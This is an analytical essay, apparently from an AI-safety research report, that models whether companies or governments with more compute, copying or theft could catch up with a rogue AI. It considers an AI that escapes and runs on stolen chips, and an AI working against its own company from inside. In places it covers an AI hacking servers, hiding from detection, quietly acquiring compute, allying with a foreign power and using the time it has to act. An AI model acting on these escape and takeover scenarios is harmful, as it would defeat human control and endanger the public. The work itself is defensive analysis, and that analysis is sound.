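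The data can't show which version is right. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that the ratio of research compute to training compute was one third at every company and in every year. The size of the ratio would not affect their results, but a change in it over time would, and they say the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The size of the ratio is also disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

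Forethought offers several replies to the bottleneck objection. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more of them. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could experiment at that scale. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. And AI researchers with plenty of time to think could choose better experiments, stop them once the result was clear, or use methods that need little compute, such as scaffolding.

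The second version of the model addresses the first two replies. If an AI uses better algorithms to build a more capable frontier model, the relevant experiments also need more compute, so the same hardware can't run more of them. A fixed ability to extrapolate from models a thousandth of the size allows a thousand times more experiments, but that is a one-time gain. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Whether they can is an open question, and the history of human research is a poor guide because compute was growing throughout.

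That growth may also have made ideas easier to find, since each new scale of hardware gave researchers new easy improvements to make. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If so, progress on fixed hardware might slow sharply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this slowdown might be avoidable. Companies may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected more compute every year, and an AI limited to one data centre would look for different ones.

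Forethought lowers its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. This halves its earlier range, the same reduction that Whitfill and Wu's middle case gives if labour and compute have equal weight. The lower range applies to an attacker confined to the data centre it has seized.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

All these estimates of r describe a future in which AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of it. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or hardware if

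r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1.

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the other changes by 1%. If AI did all the research and its labour grew in proportion to software efficiency, the two responses would multiply to 1, and the condition would reduce to the usual one, r > 1.

They set r at 1 because efficiency, staff and computing hardware have each grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI built by combining many tests of AI models. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. At this rate, feedback can sustain itself only if every extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

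Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. Since then, Anthropic's staff have reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9% a point, whereas the threshold would require a gain of around tenfold. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not under way, but stress that the calculation is rough.

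A different estimate of efficiency growth could change the result. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold for all methods together. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7% a point, which the 9% exceeds. Efficiency growth is also the largest single source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also measures how much faster people work, and research needs compute too, so the whole process would speed up less.

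The average may also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If recent points on the index help researchers more than earlier ones, the feedback could be closer to the threshold than one would infer from the 9% figure.

### What the companies report about themselves

Most evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies that build AI, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The fourfold figure is from a survey Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.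 OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures r, and some are only loosely related to it. An engineer who merges eight times as much code does not necessarily make eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that its researchers find the tools valuable, but it is also a large increase in an input. If software efficiency does not improve faster to match, r will turn out to be lower than the older data imply.

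Evidence from outside the companies suggests smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which is also a self-assessment. In another METR study, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human researchers kept finding more as spending rose. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that running more copies of today's AI adds little to research once the easy ideas are gone.

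### Fast progress is not proof

Suppose the companies' figures are right and AI research really has become several times faster. This still would not show that growth has begun to feed itself. In Burtsev's model, it does so only when R is above the threshold of 1. In full, this ratio is

R equals the gain in research productivity from better AI, multiplied by the share of that gain that reaches the next system, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder.

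The share in the middle allows for improvements that are never adopted, for example because people have no time to review them or the new system fails its tests. The formula leaves out hiring more staff or buying more compute because these speed up research but also use up the easy ideas sooner, and in the basic model the two effects cancel.

Rapid growth can therefore occur with R below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations R never reaches 1, yet feedback makes broadly competent AI arrive almost three years earlier and the more capable AI about 22 years earlier. R can also be above 1 without anyone noticing, because when R is just above 1 each gain is only slightly larger than the one before, which looks like ordinary progress. R can then fall below 1 again as research gets harder, and in another simulation this happens well before AI becomes broadly competent.

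Testing each company separately might not be enough either. If improvements spread between companies, the industry as a whole can be above the threshold while each company is below it. An attacker that cut itself off from this exchange might lose the feedback that drove its progress.

Burtsev proposes measuring whether each improvement in AI is becoming more effective at producing the next one. Without this data, the defender's backers could watch the attacker's abilities rise and still not know how long the rise would sustain itself.

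### Close to the threshold

Current evidence suggests that self-improvement is speeding up AI research but is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating it by itself. Staff and hardware are also still growing quickly. When feedback is this weak and inputs grow steadily, capability grows roughly exponentially, so if one side trails the other by a fixed time, the relative gap stays roughly constant. Today's measurements therefore give no strong reason to expect self-improvement alone to widen the gap.

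Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the estimates don't settle whether the gap widens or closes. The figures here assume that the defender is three months behind an attacker whose capability is doubling every four months, and that AI researchers never duplicate each other's work. With Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, an r of 1.07, the relative gap grows only from 1.67 to about 1.8 over a year. At r = 2, the top of Forethought's range for fixed hardware, it grows from 1.6 to 2.4 in six months and increases without limit by the end of the year. At r = 0.5, the bottom of that range, it shrinks from 2.1 to 1.3 in six months.

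The early months could still be dangerous if r is below 1. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and automation has cut the first doubling to one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but capability still grows about 30-fold within a year. If the defender reached automation three months after the attacker, it would start about a factor of five behind, and the gap would not fall below a factor of two until almost nine months after the attacker's automation.

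The gap could widen if AI takes over the parts of research that still depend on people, since each gain in capability would then add more to research effort. It could close if experiments at frontier scale prove indispensable or the easy improvements run out. The most useful number would be the current rate of efficiency progress inside the leading companies, but outsiders can only estimate it because the companies publish too little about their training compute.

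## Can a defender with more compute overtake an attacker that starts ahead?

With equal hardware and no copying, a defender that starts three months behind stays three months behind. But a defender backed by companies and governments may have far more hardware, and so take less time over each stage of progress than the attacker did.

Jones's equation shows how much less. Let A again be the efficiency of a side's software, which stands for its capability, and let C be its compute. The number of AI researchers it can run is proportional to A × C, so

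rate of improvement = k × C^λ × A^p,

where p is 1 + λ − β, as before. This is the earlier growth law with one new factor, C^λ, which speeds up improvement by the same proportion at every level of capability. A side with twice the compute goes through the same levels in the same order, but it does so twice as fast if AI researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

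The results below come from working through this equation, not from a published study. Suppose the defender has c times the attacker's compute and both amounts stay fixed. In one month the defender advances as far as the attacker does in c^λ months, while the attacker moves on by one month. The lag L therefore shrinks by c^λ − 1 months every month, and

time to overtake = L / (c^λ − 1).

For a defender three months behind, the formula gives these times:

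| Defender's compute relative to the attacker's | Time to overtake if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 12 months | 25 months |
| 1.5 times | 6 months | 13 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 1 month | 3 months |
| 10 times | 10 days | 6 weeks |

The shortest catch-up times are too optimistic. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, although smaller improvements after training take much less time. Extra chips help the defender find better methods sooner, but to catch up in ten days it would also have to train its successors far faster than anyone does now.

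The returns to research, r, do not appear in the formula. A defender with twice the compute and λ = 1 makes up a three-month lag in three months whether r is 0.5 or 1.5. The value of r determines how unequal the two sides become afterwards and, if r is above 1, whether the attacker's growth runs away before the defender catches up.

### What the returns to research change

If r is below 1, the head start eventually stops mattering. Capability is then proportional to (C^λ × t)^(1/(β − λ)), where t is the time a side has been improving, and a difference of a few months in t becomes negligible as t grows. Only the difference in compute remains, so

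long-run capability ratio = c^(r/(1 − r)).

With twice the compute, the defender ends up twice as capable as the attacker at r = 0.5, about 5 times as capable at r = 0.7 and 512 times at r = 0.9. Reaching 512 would take a very long time. At r = 0.9, if the attacker's capability is now growing at a rate that would double it in four months, a defender that starts three months behind is about 3 times as capable as the attacker after a year and 18 times after three years. Both sides might well reach the limits of their hardware before the ratio came near 512.

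At r = 1, both sides grow exponentially, and the defender's growth rate is c^λ times the attacker's. If the attacker doubles its capability every four months and the defender every two, the defender gains one doubling on the attacker every four months. A three-month lag at the attacker's pace leaves the defender behind by a factor of 1.68, which it makes up in three months. It makes up a factor of 4 in eight months. Once ahead, the defender extends its lead for as long as the exponential growth lasts.

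If r is above 1, the defender can run out of time. The attacker's capability heads for an asymptote m months away, and the defender overtakes only if L / (c^λ − 1) is less than m. If the attacker is ahead by a factor of G in capability, this condition becomes

c > G^(1 − 1/r).

To overtake the attacker, a defender behind by a factor of 4 needs 1.26 times the attacker's compute at r = 1.2 and twice the attacker's compute at r = 2. The outcome depends on which system has the higher percentage growth rate. If the defender's starts higher, the relative gap shrinks, which further raises the defender's growth rate relative to the attacker's. If it starts lower, the gap keeps widening.

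A small difference in compute can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose r = 2, λ = 1, and the attacker starts four times as capable as the defender, improving at a pace that would double its capability in four months. The attacker's asymptote is then about 11.5 months away. A defender with 2.2 times the attacker's compute draws level after 9.6 months, but one with 1.8 times never does. Even when the defender has 2.2 times the compute, the attacker is still three times as capable after six months, so someone watching the gap might not be able to tell for a long time whether the defender would catch up.

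The defender also needs more compute the longer it waits. Suppose both sides start with equal compute, the defender is three months behind, and the other figures are the same. If the defender obtained more chips today, it would need 1.26 times the attacker's compute. It would need 1.5 times if it waited six months, 2.2 times if it waited nine, and about 6.5 times if it waited eleven.

However, because 1 − 1/r is always less than 1, the defender never needs a compute advantage larger than the attacker's software advantage. If the defender has four times the attacker's chips and a quarter of its software efficiency, it can run as many AI researchers as the attacker, and in this model it always overtakes. The model's weak point is its assumption that many less capable researchers can replace fewer better ones, which Tadepalli finds implausible for AI.

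A shortage of experiments would help a defender that has worse software but more compute. The attacker's better software gives it more research labour per chip, but extra labour achieves little if experiments are the bottleneck, whereas the defender can use its extra chips to run more experiments. In the extreme case where only experiments matter, the rate of improvement is k × C^λ × A^(1 − β). The exponent on A is below 1, so there is no asymptote, and the side with more compute always overtakes eventually. Whitfill and Wu could neither confirm nor rule out this compute bottleneck.

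### An escaped AI with few chips

An AI that escapes from its developer leaves most of its hardware behind. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. In January 2027, the company's safety team finds that if its latest model escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The scenario leaves open how well the model would do over the following weeks.

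Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the computing power of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, or at most about 1.3 million each on average. An escaped AI running on 10,000 H100s would have roughly a hundredth of that average.

Suppose the AI was three months ahead of a rival company's AI when it escaped, and the two had similar hardware until then. If λ is 1, the escaped AI improves at a hundredth of its former speed, while the rival continues at full speed and catches up after three months and a day. If λ is 0.5, the escaped AI improves at a tenth of its former speed, and the rival needs about ten days longer. Even with high returns to research (r = 2), the escaped AI would keep its lead only if its software were more than 10,000 times as efficient as the rival's.

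To stay ahead, then, the escaped AI would need about as much hardware as a leading company has. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects owning the equivalent of one H100 to cost about $20,000 in 2026, so a million would cost about $20 billion. The AI might steal access to chips instead, but it would have to steal a great deal of computing power without being noticed, or keep it after being discovered.

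An attacker with 10,000 chips could still do a lot of harm. Dean expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. That is about one copy per H100-equivalent, mostly on chips designed for running models. An equally capable attacker with 10,000 chips could run roughly 10,000 copies of itself. It would lose a long research race against a large company, but it may be able to complete its attack before the race is over.

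### An attacker inside the leading company

The defender is much worse off if the attacker is the leading company's own AI and can use the company's hardware. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's newest model is working against the company by September 2027. In August, OpenBrain uses 20% of the world's AI compute. US companies, including OpenBrain, have a combined 70% and China has 10%, which leaves 20% for everyone else.

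These shares allow a rough calculation of which defender could catch up with OpenBrain's AI from three months behind.

| Defender | Share of world compute | Compared with the attacker | Time to overtake if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's national project | 10% | 0.5 times | Never | Never |
| All other US companies | 50% | 2.5 times | 2 months | 5 months |
| Other US companies and China | 60% | 3 times | 6 weeks | 4 months |
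| Everyone else in the world | 80% | 4 times | 1 month | 3 months |

No single defender in the scenario has more compute than the attacker. China's project, DeepCent, is two months behind in August 2027 and progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips. If that means each stage takes twice as long, its lag grows by two weeks every month. The gap is also expected to grow in the scenario.

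The other rows assume that rival companies or states pool their chips and work as one project, which they would have to agree to do within weeks. They would also need to put all their compute into research, as the attacker is assumed to do. In the scenario, the other US companies are more than three months behind, because in July their models are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January. With a six-month lag and λ = 1, they would catch up after four months, which is December 2027 if they start in August. In the version of the story where the race continues, that is the month OpenBrain builds an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

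In the AI 2027 scenario, one of the US government's contingency plans would weaken the defence if OpenBrain's own AI were the attacker. If America's lead is in danger, the government would take the data centres of the trailing US companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute to 50%. This makes sense against China, which would then have a fifth of OpenBrain's compute instead of half. But it would also leave the rest of the world with only the other 50%, reducing its possible compute advantage over OpenBrain's AI from 4 to 1 to parity at best. The plan therefore helps the defender only if OpenBrain's AI can be trusted, and the government doesn't know whether it can.

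A company may also use more compute than it owns. Dean forecasts that a leading company will use about 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027 but own only about 6%. If the owners of the rented data centres cut off the attacker and lent the chips to the other US companies, the attacker's share would fall from 20% to 6% and the defender's would rise from 50% to 64%. The defender would then have more than 10 times the attacker's compute, up from 2.5 times. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already mostly use compute that belongs to cloud companies, and that five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025.

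Cutting off the attacker's chips would work only if their owners found out in time and the attacker had not already copied itself elsewhere. Officials in the scenario agree on a system for emergency shutdowns of data centres where someone detects suspicious activity, but nobody is sure what a plan against a rogue AI should look like.

Compute was less concentrated at the end of 2025 than it is in the scenario. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation, so an attacker inside one of them would probably have had much less than 20%. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI, although they may also use chips owned by others. Dean expects concentration to increase, with OpenAI's share of compute use rising from 5% at the end of 2024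 to 20% at the end of 2027 if it is the leading company.

According to Sytsma, a data centre project takes 1.25 to 5.5 years and a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years, so new construction would come too late to change each side's share of compute in a takeoff that lasts a few months. During such a takeoff, the shares change when someone redirects, seizes or switches off existing chips. Over several years, the side with better AI can increase its share, because it can earn more and buy more hardware.

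### When a lead pays for more hardware

Sytsma's model of two competing economies follows three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap describes how productive each side's AI is, the deployment gap how widely each side uses it, and the hardware gap how much equipment each has to run it on. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a constant gap means that the relative gap stays the same. At first the leader also gets an outside push, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps change as follows, with the parameters renamed here:

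growth of technology gap = learning × deployment gap − u × technology gap

growth of deployment gap = uptake × technology gap − v × deployment gap − hardware penalty

growth of hardware gap = reinvestment × income gap − w × hardware gap

Learning is the improvement an AI gains from wider use, for example through the data it collects. Uptake is the extra use that better AI attracts, and reinvestment is the extra hardware that higher income pays for. The rates u, v and w describe how quickly each gap would close on its own as the follower imitates the leader, adopts AI and builds hardware. The hardware penalty applies only when the leader wants to deploy AI more widely than its hardware advantage allows. In that case, only the deployment its hardware can support contributes to learning.

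If u is negative, the technology gap widens on its own, because the leader's better AI speeds up the leader's research. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion, and in it the gaps always diverge. If u is positive, the gaps can still diverge in two ways.

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow if

learning × uptake > u × v.

Sytsma calls this the flywheel. Wider use improves the AI, and better AI leads to wider use, faster than the follower can close either gap. When hardware is the bottleneck and investment responds quickly to profits, the gaps grow if

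learning × reinvestment > u × (w − reinvestment).

In a hardware moat, the leader spends its higher income on hardware, which improves its AI and raises its income again. A chip shortage slows the leader at first but can later keep the follower out. The condition for the moat is more complicated if investment responds slowly, but when hardware is plentiful, slow investment only delays the divergence in income.

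In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, whether the gaps grow or shrink depends on hardware. Learning is 0.2, uptake is 0.4, reinvestment is 0.05, and each gap would close by itself at a rate of 0.15 a year. With plentiful hardware the gaps grow, because 0.2 × 0.4 (0.08) is more than 0.15 × 0.15 (0.0225). With scarce hardware they shrink, because 0.2 × 0.05 (0.01) is less than 0.15 × 0.10 (0.015). But if reinvestment rose from 0.05 to just 0.065, the moat would form and the gaps would grow again.

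Because nobody knows the true parameters, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges. The gaps converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start hardly affected whether the gaps converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%.

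Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion, 80 were driven by the hardware moat, and 2 by the flywheel. Pure flywheels are rare because growing use soon leads to a hardware shortage, after which the moat becomes the main cause of the gap. Sytsma reports that reaching the 100-fold gap typically took about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though a few runs with an explosion took only three.

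The frequencies reflect Sytsma's chosen parameter ranges more than real conditions. Sytsma drew u evenly from −0.5 to 0.3, so it was negative in about 62% of the runs, and those runs were bound to diverge. We can use the growth law to compare this range with the measured returns. If two sides have equal compute and neither copies the other, a small gap in the logarithm of capability grows at about (p − 1) times the leader's own growth rate. With capability doubling every four months and λ = 1, Sytsma's range for u corresponds to an r between roughly 0.9 and 1.3. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* cites a central estimate of 1.2 for r in software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The real feedback could therefore be considerably stronger than in any of the simulations, or weak enough that the gap closes much faster.

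### Denying the leader hardware

Sytsma also tested two policies, denial and containment, that the follower could use once the leader's income was five times its own. Denial combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions that keep the leader from turning its income into more hardware. Containment uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI.

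| Policy in its strongest version | 100-fold gap prevented, without an intelligence explosion | With an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 93% of cases | 12% |
| Containment | 19% | 1% |

The column without an intelligence explosion is based on only about 80 runs. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. When the follower started strong denial well before the fivefold gap, it prevented the extreme outcome in about a quarter of the intelligence explosions, and this share fell quickly the longer it waited. Without an explosion, starting early made little difference to strong denial but more to the weaker versions.

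Denial does badly against an intelligence explosion partly because Sytsma's model, for simplicity, has no direct link from hardware to research, so the technology gap can reinforce itself without any hardware. Taking away the leader's chips then reduces what it learns from deployment but has little effect on the main cause of its growing lead. In the growth law with compute, by contrast, halving an attacker's chips halves its rate of improvement if λ is 1, however high r is. If research needs chips, denying them to the attacker should work better than the 12% suggests, provided that the defender acts before the attacker's growth runs away.

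Besides leaving out AI that escapes control, the model gives the leader a head start in everything, but an attacker may have better AI and fewer chips. Sytsma's equations can be applied to that case too. If reinvestment is raised to 0.1 in the illustrative case with scarce hardware, the gaps diverge, and a lead in hardware counts for twice as much as an equal lead in technology, measured in logarithms. An attacker whose AI is four times as good as the defender's would eventually lose if the defender had more than twice the attacker's hardware. With these values this would take decades, so it would matter in a slow takeoff but not in a fast one.

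In Sytsma's model, the follower closes the same fraction of each gap every year, however large it is. In reality, it might close a larger fraction when it is further behind, since there is more for it to copy. Sytsma notes that with this change the gap would stop growing at a very large size instead of growing forever.

### Who invests more?

Sytsma treats reinvestment as a fixed parameter, but in practice each side decides how much to spend. The leader can afford more, and every chip it buys runs better software. The follower may be more willing to spend, especially if it expects no other chance to compete. In *AI 2027*, China makes its largest effort when it is about six months behind. It begins to nationalise AI research and sends over 80% of its new chips to a single site, and by August 2027 almost all of its compute goes to one project.

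A defender's backers would have an even stronger reason to spend if they knew that the attacker intended to seize control. Sytsma's range for extra spending on AI infrastructure runs from 0.3% of national income a year, which is close to the current level, to 10%, which would be a wartime mobilisation. But if the attacker is inside a trusted company, the backers have no reason to mobilise until they discover it, and meanwhile it can spend the company's money on its own growth. If r is above 1, the defender needs a larger compute advantage with each month of delay.

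### Who controls the hardware supply?

How much the defender's resources help also depends on what drives AI progress. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. It expects AI to automate software research first and chip production last. Its estimates of whether progress would accelerate are rough and exclude human obstacles such as regulation.

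| What AI has automated | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Who has power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | About 50% | 10^12-fold | Owners of existing chips and algorithms |
| Software and chip design | About 75% | 10^18-fold | The same, plus firms in the chip supply chain |
| Software, chip design and chip production | About 90% | 10^23-fold with energy captured on Earth | All of these, plus mining, construction and energy |

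Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. The figures for possible growth are estimates of how far effective compute could rise before it reaches physical limits.

Self-improvement through software alone suits an attacker best because it needs no new factories or outside suppliers, so an AI that had captured a data centre could keep improving by itself. Forethought warns that power could end up with a single company if an intelligence explosion is large enough for the frontrunner to pull very far ahead. Since the hardware stays the same, the fixed-compute calculations apply, and a defender with more chips can overtake the attacker if it has enough of them early enough.

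When progress also depends on chip design, an attacker that designs a better chip would still need companies in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to make the chip and the machines that produce it. Turning a new design into a useful stock of chips takes many months, which gives the defender's allies time to refuse to help. But an attacker that still passes for an ordinary company could order the chips as a normal customer.

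Chip production involves so many industries that Forethought expects power to be most widely spread in this case. It also expects countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, to play a larger role. Their larger role helps the defender only if they are on its side. An attacker could look for a government willing to build for it, and the intelligence agencies in *AI 2027* worry most about a rogue AI that allies with a foreign power.

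Forethought describes several ways the loops might follow one another. In one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows, and the later growth from chips begins slowly. The attacker's software lead would shrink as both sides ran out of improvements, and the side with more hardware and better access to factories would gain the advantage. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens chip-making delays before software progress slows. The defender would then have to use its larger stock of chips within those months, because the attacker might no longer need the existing factories afterwards.

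## How much of a lead can copying, distillation and theft remove?

A defender can also catch up by using what the attacker has already worked out. How much this helps depends first on whether one AI's improvements are useful to another. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and their exchange became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

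Yudkowsky expected a "foom", a fast, local increase in capability, within weeks or hours, that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes this definition. Yudkowsky (2008) thought improvements would stay local because AI systems differ too much to exchange what they know. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, and would then in effect think in different languages. AI developers at the time rarely bought ready-made knowledge for a new system, because they found it easier to let the system learn everything again from standard examples.

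Hanson's *Shared AI Wins* (2008) answered that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then converge on a standard, which marginalizes those who stick with an unusual design. He argued that academic researchers neglect compatibility but commercial developers try much harder to share. Since an AI needs a lot of knowledge as well as a good design, he expected groups that share improvements to beat loners who start from scratch.

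Today's language models support parts of both views. Their internal workings are still mostly incompatible, but they all read and write text, so one model can learn from what another has written. This makes copying much easier than Yudkowsky expected, if the copier has access to the leader's output, its methods or the model itself. An AI can prevent this access by hiding. Hanson remarked that an AI that became visible one year into a two-year foom would give the world a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

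### Where copying stops closing the gap

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, gave a simple economic model of a follower that copies. Each year, the follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the techniques it uses and the best available knowledge. They assumed that education raises this fraction, because better-educated American farmers had adopted new techniques earlier. As long as knowledge keeps advancing, the gap never disappears. The follower gains less from copying as the gap narrows, so the gap shrinks only until the follower and the leader are improving at the same rate.

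The follower in this model does no research of its own. To describe a defender that also does research, we can add its own growth and measure the gap as the natural logarithm of the relative gap:

monthly change in log gap = attacker's growth − defender's own growth − d × log gap.

Here d is the diffusion rate, the fraction of the gap that the defender closes by copying each month. The gap stops changing when

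log gap = (attacker's growth − defender's own growth) / d.

Suppose the attacker's capability grows at 0.173 a month, doubling every four months. The defender's own research adds 0.05 a month, which alone would double its capability every 14 months, and d is 0.1. The log gap then settles at 1.23, so the attacker is 3.4 times as capable and about seven months ahead.

A defender that starts three months behind therefore loses ground despite copying, because its own research is slow. After two years it is behind by a factor of 3.2, compared with 32 if it had copied nothing.

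The table shows what happens if self-improvement triples the pace of research on both sides.

| | Diffusion rate | Relative gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 0.1 | 3.4 | 7 months |
| Research three times as fast | 0.1 | 40 | 7 months |
| Research and copying three times as fast | 0.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 months |

The lag does not change in the middle row because it depends only on how the two growth rates compare and on how fast the defender copies:

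time lag = (1 − defender's own growth / attacker's growth) / d.

With these growth rates, the defender would need a diffusion rate of about 0.24 to keep its lag at three months.

Whether copying would speed up is disputed. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to continue at human speed, but AI systems could also do the spying. If they improve faster at breaking into computers than at protecting them, theft would speed up and the lag would shrink. Some parts of copying are harder to accelerate, such as training a large model on what was stolen.

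The factor of 40 also depends on measuring the gap in logarithms. In the original version by Nelson and Phelps, the follower closes a fixed fraction of the absolute gap, so a follower that is far behind can multiply its capability within a month by copying. If we add the defender's own research to that version, the same numbers give a relative gap of 2.2 at the starting pace and only 4.7 when research triples, while the lag falls from 4.6 months to 3. The original version is much more favourable to the defender, but it assumes that a weak system can absorb the work of a far stronger one.

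### A follower that mostly copies

In Gan's model, the follower does its own research and also copies the leader. On the model's capability index, which runs from 0 to 1, Gan gives the follower's progress as

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The follower's own research speeds up as its hardware grows and its AI improves, just as the leader's does. The diffusion rate δ is 10.6% a month and, unlike d, applies to the absolute gap on the index.

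Gan chose the numbers so that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. To meet both conditions, the follower has to get 81% of its initial progress from copying. The follower's own research achieves only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would achieve.

The two targets come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*. According to Gan, the post puts the lead at four to eight months and the catch-up time at roughly a year. These are judgements in a worked example, and Gan calls the resulting calibration illustrative. The 81% is especially uncertain because nobody measured it. In a simplified version of the model where the follower's own research speed is constant, copying would supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead were four months and 58% if it were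 eight.

Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because copying slows down as the gap closes. The follower covers the last stretch almost entirely by its own research. Gan proves that, when that research has a constant speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower does nearly all its own research, u is close to zero and the catch-up time equals the lag. If it copies four times as much as it discovers, the catch-up time is about twice the lag. The logarithmic model behaves in the same way: a defender seven months behind at the starting pace would need a little over 12 months to reach an attacker that stopped.

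Two followers with the same lag can therefore differ a good deal in how quickly they would catch up. In the table, which draws on Gan, every follower starts six months behind.

| Share of follower's initial progress from copying | Follower's research compute, as a share of the leader's | Time to reach a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12 months |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months |
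| None | 50% | 6 months |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months |

The follower with equal compute needs only 4.4 months, less than its lag, because hardware has grown since the leader covered the same stretch.

The follower does far worse if the leader keeps going. If both sides continue at full speed, Gan's equations put the follower that mostly copies at only 0.36 on the index when the leader finishes at 1. By then its lag has shrunk from six months to just under five, but the capability gap has grown from 0.06 to 0.64. A follower that has the leader's hardware and copies nothing would be 0.39 behind at that point. So in this scenario, access to chips helps the follower more than access to the leader's ideas.

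### The attacker will not stop voluntarily

Gan's leader is a country that wants to pause for safety and needs to know how long it can do so without losing its lead. If the leader is an attacker, it doesn't want to pause, and the defender needs to know how much it must slow the attacker down.

Gan shows that, when both sides' research runs at constant speed, the gap between a leader that keeps advancing and a follower that copies settles at

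(leader's pace − follower's own research) / δ.

A follower can overtake the leader only by doing research faster than the leader does, because once the two are level there is nothing left to copy. A higher diffusion rate therefore brings a trailing defender closer to the attacker but can't put it ahead.

In the calibrated model, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when the two are equally capable. Four times the compute only doubles the pace of research in this model, so the leader can stay ahead with less than 2% of its usual research compute. A defender in the follower's position would have to take away more than 98% of the attacker's research compute before it could overtake, compared with a little more than half for a defender that had half the attacker's compute.

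A follower still needs time to overtake a leader that has cut its research. In one of Gan's examples, the leader cuts research to 0.5% of its compute, a hundredth of the usual amount, and the follower passes it after about 20 months. If the leader were an attacker in hiding with that much compute for research, it would have those 20 months to act.

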